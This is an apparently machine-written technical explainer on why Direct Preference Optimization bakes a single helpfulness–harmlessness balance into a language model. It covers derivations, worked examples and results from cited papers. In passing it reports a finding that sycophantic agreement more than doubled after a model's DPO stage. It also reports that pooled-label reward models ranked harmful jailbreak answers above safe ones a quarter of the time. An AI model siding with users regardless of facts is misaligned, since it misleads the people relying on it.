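# Why Direct Preference Optimization lacks a mechanism for adjusting trade-offs at inference time

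## What DPO trains, and what it means to adjust a trade-off

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind early chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers of open models now routinely use DPO to help turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

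Users judge an assistant on several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and improving one can worsen another. DPO produces a model with a single balance between these qualities. If a hospital later wants more caution, or a programmer wants shorter answers, DPO itself offers no setting for adjusting the balance.

### From text predictor to preferred answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

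$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Researchers call π a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network.

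A model pre-trained on a huge body of text can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Because the model learns by imitating these responses, someone has to supply good ones. Comparing two responses is often easier than writing an ideal one, which is the practical reason to use preference pairs.

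OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, includes a preference pair about the weather. The prompt asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred response describes morning clouds giving way to sun, with a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The other response is one sentence saying that it is not particularly cold. The training data records which response was preferred but not why. Presumably the longer one was preferred for its detail, though someone who values brevity might have picked the other.

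To learn from verdicts, one needs an assumption about how they arise. RLHF and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

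Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The model compresses whatever mixture of qualities the judge had in mind into a single number, r, for each response.

RLHF uses this formula in two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to assign rewards under which the recorded choices are probable. They then use reinforcement learning to change the policy: the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

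$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and training shifts them to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained to maximize reward without a penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

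RLHF works, but it keeps several large networks in memory, constantly generates new text during training, and can be unstable. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, both measured against the reference model. When summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

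### How developers use DPO now

DPO spread because it was easy to run. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that it took until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work. The models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed.

By 2026 DPO was usually one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main techniques of modern post-training. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using more than 200,000 preference pairs and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as earlier models that relied on DPO. The stages and their order vary. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe an AMD model trained with DPO between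 SFT and reinforcement learning. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of Japanese-English models, describes a recipe with no reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts DPO after reinforcement learning, where it raised the average score on a suite of development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

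| Report and model | Order of stages | Preference pairs | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Instella-MoE | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 150,000 | 5 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 8B model | SFT, DPO | 154,561 | 0.5 |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B model | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | 245,898, then new pairs generated during training | 25, then 0.1 |

These values of β are not directly comparable. The Apertus team used 25 with a version of DPO that divides log probabilities by the length of the response, whereas the LLM-jp team summed them over the whole response.

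The content of the pairs has also changed, and few of these projects ask people to compare answers. The Apertus team had 24 models answer each prompt, had another model score the answers, and paired the best with the worst. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats DPO mainly as a way to add capability. Its developers found that training their model further to imitate a stronger model's reasoning hurt it, but that the same reasoning helped when they paired it with much worse reasoning. The preferences in such data partly reflect which model was stronger.

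Commercial services have also offered DPO, though OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers cannot create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines documents DPO for Tinker, its training service, and Microsoft (2026) presents the method to developers as a way to avoid the complexity of RLHF.

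### Staying close versus choosing a balance

"The trade-off" in DPO can mean either of two things, and conflating them causes a lot of confusion.

One trade-off is between following the preferences and staying near the reference model, and β controls it. Suppose the policy that moved from 50/50 to 90/10 now favours a response with reward 1 over one with reward 0. Expected reward rises by 0.4, and the divergence is 0.37. The penalty is β times the divergence, so it is about 0.04 when β is 0.1, much less than the gain in reward, but about 0.74 when β is 2, which is more than the gain. OpenAI lets customers choose a β between 0 and 2, with high values favouring the model's previous behaviour, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends starting at 0.1.

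β is a training setting. To plot how much reward DPO gains for a given divergence, Rafailov and colleagues trained separate models with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and measured each one as training went on. Every point on their curve is a different set of parameters.

The other trade-off is between objectives, the separate qualities on which people judge a response. Give each objective i its own reward r_i and a trade-off weight w_i, where the trade-off weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The total reward is then

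$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose a question about a risky home repair has two possible responses. A detailed one scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a cautious one scores the reverse. With trade-off weights w = (0.7, 0.3), the detailed response has the higher total, 0.7 against 0.3. Swapping the weights gives the cautious response the higher total. Changing β cannot reverse the order of the totals. A lower β makes the policy favour the higher-scoring response more heavily, and a higher β keeps the policy nearer the reference model.

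Changing β in training changes how far the model moves from its starting point, but w sets the direction. A lower β moves the model further, and both its helpfulness and its harmlessness may change along the way. β is easy to confuse with w because a plot of the two scores for several values of β can look like a range of trade-offs to choose from.

In real training runs, w is often implicit. For example, in its offline stage, the Apertus team scored responses for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, then averaged the four scores before choosing pairs. This gives each criterion a trade-off weight of one quarter.

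### When objectives conflict

Balancing objectives matters only if no single model can do best on all of them. The Pareto front is the usual description of these limits. It is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose a developer has four versions of an assistant, with invented scores out of ten.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at w = (0.8, 0.2) | Total at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Total at w = (0.2, 0.8) |
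|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B beats D on both counts, so there is no reason to choose D. Versions A, B and C form the front, where moving from one version to another lowers one of the two scores. The trade-off weights determine which version is selected: A when helpfulness counts for most, C when harmlessness does, and B for weights in between. If B had scored 6 and 5, it would still be on the front, since neither A nor C would beat it on both counts, but no choice of w would select it. A weighted sum can miss points where the front bends inwards.

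*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou et al., NAACL 2025) measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in responses from Phi-2, a small language model. The responses were generated on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. One reward model scored each response for helpfulness, and another scored it for harmlessness. Spearman's rank correlation is +1 when two scores put the responses in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. Here it was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, which means that more helpful responses tended to be less harmless.

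The scores are noisy because the reward models had accuracies between 0.73 and 0.78. Some of the correlation may also come from the prompts, since a dangerous request invites either a useful answer or a safe one, while a harmless request can get an answer that is both. The responses came from one small model, so they do not show the limit of what other models could achieve.

In the same paper's fine-tuning results, though, the choice of dataset also determined which quality improved and which declined. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, its helpfulness score rose from 0.47 to 1.35 and its harmlessness score fell from −0.17 to −0.55. With SafeRLHF, helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 0.97 and harmlessness rose from −0.55 to −0.14.

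Some pairs of objectives leave little to trade off. The four scores in *Apertus 1.5* correlated so highly that its developers used only helpfulness in the later, online stage of training. A control for trading honesty against truthfulness, as measured by those scores, would have had little effect. DPO can also change a quality that nobody intended to change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, roughly the habit of siding with the user regardless of the facts, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after its DPO stage and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

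Different users also want different points on the front. Fu and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student with a technical question and a five-year-old looking for a playmate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that conventional DPO assumes all annotators have the same preferences, which can skew the model towards the majority.

### What counts as an inference-time mechanism

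Inference time is the period when a trained model is in use and its parameters no longer change. An inference-time mechanism is an input or setting that shifts the model's output distribution in a known direction without further training. If the setting is s, the resulting policy is π(y | x, s). For s to control objective i, raising s should raise the average of r_i over the model's responses, and the developer should know this before generating any responses.

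Changing β fails the test because it requires retraining. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, can be adjusted without training and affects the output. But it doesn't control the trade-off between objectives, because raising it has no fixed effect on harmlessness.

An instruction in the prompt can adjust a trade-off at inference time wherever its effect is reliable. Many DPO models will give shorter answers when asked to be brief, for example. This ability comes from training examples that pair instructions with suitable responses, and DPO pairs can strengthen it if the judge prefers responses that follow instructions. DPO "lacks a mechanism" in the narrower sense that its objective has no separate variable for the balance.

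LLM-jp-4, one of the models above, has a control of this kind for reasoning effort. It is a line in the system message, the hidden text that precedes a conversation. The developers built separate SFT examples for low, medium and high effort, so the model learned how to respond to each setting. Changing the line from low to medium raises the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a Japanese conversation benchmark from 7.23 to 7.54 out of 10, with the same parameters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* shows that 1,193 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 154,561 preference pairs, under 1%, came from the safety source. The developers pooled these pairs with the rest, and the system message has no line for adjusting the balance between helpfulness and safety.

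## Why the DPO objective leaves one fixed balance

DPO would not by itself have given LLM-jp-4 a line for safety. The reason is how Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss, the quantity that training minimises. They began with the objective that RLHF maximises and rearranged it until the separate reward model dropped out. A developer can include trade-off weights at the start of that derivation, but they do not appear in the final loss.

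### Where the trade-off weights start

Suppose a model can give only three responses to some prompt. The numbers are invented, and β is 1 throughout unless stated otherwise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness reward, r₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmlessness reward, r₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

A is the most helpful and the least harmless, C is the reverse, and B does fairly well on both. The task is to find the policy that maximises

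$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from this expression and keep the trade-off weights w in every later step. They optimize the policy for a fixed w, so each w defines a separate problem with its own best policy. They therefore describe the goal as a set of policies, one for each w.

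Standard DPO starts from the same expression, with a single reward r in place of the weighted sum. The rest of the derivation is the same whether or not r is a sum. With weights w = (0.5, 0.5), the three responses have total rewards of 1, 1.25 and 1. With w = (0.8, 0.2), the totals are 1.6, 1.1 and 0.4.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, write r for the total reward. Moving the penalty inside the average and collecting terms gives

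$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The term β log Z(x) has the same value for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*, where the divergence is zero.

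Under the best policy, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its reward divided by β. Dividing these products by their sum Z(x), known as the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the products for A, B and C are 0.4e¹ ≈ 1.087, 0.4e^1.25 ≈ 1.396 and 0.2e¹ ≈ 0.544. Dividing each by their sum, 3.027, gives the first policy below.

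| Trade-off weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.180 |
| w = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.569 | 0.345 | 0.086 |

Giving helpfulness more of the total moves A from second place to first, as it should. On paper, the trade-off weights are still easy to find at this stage, because the exponential of a sum splits into a product:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{w_1 r_1(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{w_2 r_2(x,y)/\beta}$$

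If the two exponential factors were stored separately, someone could strengthen one and weaken the other. But a policy contains only their product, so we can't tell from B's probability of 0.461 how much came from helpfulness. The model therefore loses the separate components at this step, several lines before w disappears from the formulas.

### From the policy back to the reward

RLHF treats π\* as a target to approach by generating responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

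$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If r is a weighted sum of two rewards, the left side is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The right side contains the probabilities from the trained and reference policies, along with β and Z(x), but has no separate term for either objective.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which can be computed for any response from the trained model and the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO still involves reward modelling, since this log ratio serves as the reward model. For the policy trained at w = (0.5, 0.5), A's implicit reward is log(0.359/0.4), about −0.108. B's is 0.142 and C's is −0.108. Adding log Z, which is 1.108, to each gives the original totals of 1, 1.25 and 1.

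A and C have the same implicit reward, although one is helpful but risky and the other is safe but useless. Their opposite strengths and weaknesses combine into the same total, and the policy reflects only that total.

### The partition function cancels

The inverted formula is not yet usable, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With three responses that is trivial. With real text it is hopeless. The Bradley-Terry model removes the difficulty, since the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. Only the implicit rewards, written r̂ here, remain:

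$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In the example, B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 0.25, so B should win 56% of comparisons with A. A should win half of its comparisons with C.

Cancelling Z(x) discards the overall level of reward for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no comparison, so such a shift cannot be detected from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ordinary reward models have the same ambiguity. It is harmless here because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preference probabilities and the same best policy.

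They also prove the stronger result that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, each group of rewards that differ only by such shifts contains exactly one reward with the form of an implicit reward. DPO can therefore represent any single reward function that a Bradley-Terry reward model could, at least if the network is flexible enough. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same one-to-one correspondence between policies and rewards for a wider family of penalties than KL divergence.

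### What the loss contains

The last step replaces the ideal policy π\* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The margin m is how much more the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference model does:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

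In the compact notation of *LSC-DPO* (2026), the DPO loss for one preference pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

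The bracketed term in the DPO gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is one half at the start of training and shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less influence. Each pair contributes only one bracketed term, and the gradient has no second term through which another objective could change the direction of the update.

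The PyTorch code that Rafailov and colleagues published shows the same thing. Their loss function takes five inputs, none of which is w: the log probabilities under the policy, those under the reference model, the positions of the preferred responses, those of the rejected responses, and β.

Only the labels still reflect w. Whoever preferred B to A applied some balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, knowingly or not, and pooling pairs from several sources also creates a balance. If B wins 56% of its comparisons with A, the loss is lowest when βm is 0.25, whatever the judges' reasons were. DPO therefore fits one scalar reward, a single number for each response, to one verdict per pair.

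Some datasets have a separate preference label for each objective. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the two labels disagree, someone has to decide which response counts as y⁺ before DPO can use the pair. Zhou and colleagues avoid this decision by changing the loss. They train on the labels for one objective and add scores from separate reward models for the others, which puts w back into the formula. But w is still constant during training, and they train a new model for each value of w.

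Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, also concludes that DPO merges all the reward components into one, arrives at a single point on the Pareto front, and needs retraining to reach another. The derivation supports this with two qualifications. First, a real model may end up behind the front because its data are finite and its training imperfect. Second, the single point represents the model's whole rule for responding to prompts. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt, so a DPO model can learn to be cautious about explosives and forthcoming about pasta, but the loss provides no way to vary the balance for a given prompt.

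### What happens to β

β does appear in the loss, but not in the forward pass, the computation that turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. The value used in training has affected the parameters, and changing the number in a configuration file afterwards does nothing. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, DPO produces the solution for a given dataset and one specific β.

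Retraining with a different β would not substitute for changing w either. In the example with w = (0.5, 0.5), lowering β from 1 to 0.1 changes the best policy's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.073, 0.890 and 0.037. A is still exactly twice as likely as C, as it was under the reference model, because the two have equal total rewards and changing β does not affect their ratio. Under the policy for w = (0.8, 0.2), A is more than six times as likely as C, and no value of β can produce that ratio from equal trade-off weights. The same limit applies to a strength setting λ, which rescales a finished model's departure from the reference model during generation.

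### Why a finished model does not reveal its components

Perhaps a developer could still change the balance after training by splitting the implicit reward, which is available, into helpfulness and harmlessness. If that split were possible, adding the two back together in new proportions would be easy.

The trouble is that many pairs of rewards have the same sum. Take any function d(x, y) and define

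$$r_1' = r_1 + w_2 d, \qquad r_2' = r_2 - w_1 d$$

Then w₁r₁′ + w₂r₂′ equals w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, because the two changes cancel. Each response keeps the same total reward, so the best policy does not change. Since d can be any function, infinitely many pairs of rewards fit a given model perfectly.

For the three responses, one such alternative swaps the helpfulness of A and B and adjusts harmlessness to compensate.

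| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative helpfulness reward, r₁′ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternative harmlessness reward, r₂′ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Policy at w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.180 |
| Policy at w = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.304 | 0.612 | 0.083 |

At equal trade-off weights, the totals are again 1, 1.25 and 1, so the policy is the same as before. If a user then asks for more helpfulness, at w = (0.8, 0.2), the model should mostly give response A under the original rewards but mostly B under the alternative ones. The finished model is identical in both cases, so it contains no information about which change to make. More training data would not help, because both pairs of rewards predict the same labels.

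Even calling the model's trade-off weights "equal" depends on information from outside the model. Multiplying the original helpfulness rewards by 0.625 and the harmlessness rewards by 2.5, then setting w = (0.8, 0.2), again gives totals of 1, 1.25 and 1. The same policy therefore has equal weights under the original reward scales but weights that strongly favour helpfulness under the new ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study a version of this problem for single rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They analyse how much can be inferred about a reward from behaviour and preferences, even with unlimited data, and point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. In the example, the two pairs of rewards are interchangeable for running the model at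 its original balance, but they lead to different results at a new balance, so the ambiguity matters there.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has the same problem. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), a central limitation of the field is that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies the technique to models trained with RLHF and extracts rewards that agree closely with human judgments, but also reports this non-identifiability as a weakness. For a DPO model, the log ratio gives the total reward directly, up to a shift for each prompt, but splitting that total into its parts is hard.

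A developer can sometimes recover the harmlessness rewards, up to a constant, by using a separate measurement of helpfulness. Suppose the developer has a reliable helpfulness reward on the right scale and knows that w was (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting half the helpfulness reward from the implicit reward and doubling the remainder gives −2.215, −0.715 and −0.215, which are the harmlessness rewards 0, 1.5 and 2 shifted down by 2.215. The calculation depends on having that separate helpfulness measurement.

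The closest thing to a counter-example is Obj-Disco, the method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026). It breaks a reward signal into a few objectives described in plain language. A language model reads responses from successive stages of training and proposes objectives. The method keeps the candidate that best explains the part of the reward not yet explained, then checks with other models that the description is meaningful and that the score follows a steady trend during training. It then repeats the process. In tests with known objectives, it captured over 90% of the behaviour that the reward encouraged.

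This is impressive, but it doesn't contradict the algebra. Chen and colleagues start with saved checkpoints from the whole training run and an explicit reward signal, which provide far more information than a finished model does. They also consider only objectives that a person could understand and score. That restriction may well pick out the right explanation, just as someone who reads responses A and B can usually tell which is more helpful, but the reader supplies the extra information. Even with a good description of the old balance, the developer still has a model that follows it.

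*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) starts with several policies trained from one reference model on different rewards. It scores a small set of responses with a new target reward, then uses regression to find the combination of the policies' log ratios that best matches those scores. A single finished DPO model supplies only one log ratio, so the regression could only multiply it by a number. That would change how far the model moves from the reference model, but not the mixture of objectives.

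This holds even if DPO did not find the exact optimum, because any trained policy has an implicit reward relative to its reference model, and that reward can be split into components in infinitely many ways.

### Does RLHF have the same limit?

Little of this is specific to DPO. The formula for the best policy comes from the RLHF objective and is derived before any preference pairs are used. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a scalar reward also reflects only the total reward, not its separate components.

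The objection is right about the policy, which has a fixed balance under reinforcement learning too. Shi and colleagues describe both PPO and DPO as limited to a single reward function. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) reports that the dominant way to handle several rewards in reinforcement learning is to combine them into one weighted number and train one policy on it, and Hamidieh and colleagues note that developers must retrain from scratch whenever the reward changes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also cites a proof that RLHF and DPO give equally good policies when the reward model and the policy can represent corresponding sets of functions. So it would be wrong to recommend reinforcement learning on the grounds that its policies have an adjustable balance.

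Unlike DPO, RLHF leaves a separate reward model after training, which, as *DDO-RM* (2026) observes, can score any number of newly generated candidates. This helps with trade-offs when the developer has trained one reward model per objective. A single reward model fitted to overall preferences blends the objectives just as a DPO policy does, so the same argument about components applies to it.

With separate reward models, one way to change w is to put the new value into the sum and repeat the reinforcement learning, which requires no new labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the GPU time this takes for two tasks. Training one model by multi-objective RLHF took 13.8 GPU hours for safety and 34.0 for writing long answers to questions, compared with 4.0 and 9.4 for their extension of DPO. They trained at six values of w for safety, which comes to about 83 GPU hours with RLHF and 24 with the DPO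 extension. DPO-style training reduces the GPU time, but retraining is still a poor substitute for a control at inference time.

The other way, best-of-N sampling, needs no retraining. The model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the user receives the one with the highest weighted total. If the three candidates are A, B and C with their original rewards, w = (0.5, 0.5) selects B. Changing w to (0.8, 0.2) selects A, and (0.2, 0.8) selects C, all with the same parameters. This adjusts the trade-off at inference time, but it takes a lot of computation. Rafailov and colleagues found that performance levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 responses per prompt, and they considered the method impractical even for moderate N. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 128 because they lacked the resources for more. The method is also limited to the responses the model generates.

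| | DPO | Reinforcement learning with one overall reward model | Reinforcement learning with one reward model per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance in the finished policy | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Available scorer after training | The policy's own log ratio, already blended | A separate network, already blended | A separate network for each objective |
| What a new w requires before retraining | New labels or a different loss | New labels and a new reward model | A new w in the sum |
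| Changing w during generation | No means | No means | Best-of-N with a new total |

All training on a single reward fixes the balance between objectives. In DPO, the reward and the policy are also the same network, so changing the reward changes the policy. A standard DPO run also doesn't produce a separate scorer for any one objective, but a developer who has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can still train reward models on them and use best-of-N with a DPO policy.

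If the developer trained a separate DPO model on each objective, each model's implicit reward could serve as a score for that objective, though it may be a weaker scorer than an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, and links the difference to the implicit models' reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens.

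## Setting the balance before training

DPO fixes the balance during training, so a developer who wants a particular balance has to build it into the preference pairs or the loss. The easiest way is to collect some labels for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, then pool them in the desired proportion. However, a mix of 70% helpfulness labels and 30% harmlessness labels generally doesn't act like trade-off weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the difference is large for severe harms.

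### Pooled labels act as votes

Take responses A and C from the three-response example, with β at 1. A leads C by 2 on helpfulness and trails it by 2 on harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone judging helpfulness picks A 88.1% of the time, and someone judging harmlessness picks it 11.9% of the time. In a 70/30 mix, A's share of the votes is

$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.652$$

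Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards equals the log-odds of the vote share p, log(p/(1 − p)). For A against C, that gap is about 0.63, whereas adding the rewards with w = (0.7, 0.3) would give 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. On this pair, the 70/30 mix behaves like trade-off weights of about 0.66 and 0.34.

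A discrepancy of that size may be tolerable. But suppose a response is 1 point more helpful than its rival and 10 points less harmless. The weighted sum is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, which is firmly against the response. It still gets 51.2% of the vote, because the helpfulness judges favour it and the harmlessness judges can only vote against it, however large the difference in harmlessness. DPO would therefore slightly raise its probability relative to the rival's, and this would barely change if the response were even more dangerous.

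The mismatch also varies from pair to pair. Here are all three comparisons from the example, with the same 70/30 mix.

| Comparison | Vote share of the first response | Log-odds of the vote share | Gap from the weighted sum | Gap DPO fits to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.566 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| B against C | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| A against C | 0.652 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

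A's reward lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The log-odds break this rule, since 0.27 + 0.51 is 0.78 but the direct comparison of A and C gives 0.63. Wills and colleagues measure such failures with triangle-curl, the average squared discrepancy over all triples of responses. They prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when a single Bradley-Terry reward can explain the votes, and that a larger network cannot remove the discrepancy.

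DPO therefore produces a compromise. The last column shows the result when each pair is compared equally often. If the data compared only A with C, the gap would be 0.63 instead of 0.68. The balance depends on which responses were compared, as well as on the proportion of labels.

### What the votes add up to

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general result about "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which objective the annotator had in mind. They show that when labels depend on hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

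Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and mildly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority badly need that information. Including it gives the greater average benefit, but answers that leave it out get more votes.

Borda count and average reward can rank responses the same way, for instance when the hidden variation has the same distribution for every response. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels don't fit this condition well, because they conflict mostly over risky answers.

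Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where half the labels concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a chatbot's safety training) above a safe one.

| Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
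|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on pooled data kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness and scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, a rate nobody chose. These results come from reward models rather than DPO policies, but DPO fits the same formula to the same kind of labels.

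*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO. Its examples involve types of user instead of objectives, but the algebra is the same. In one example, some users strongly favour long summaries, an equal number strongly favour short ones, and a third group of the same size slightly favours medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones. In another example, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

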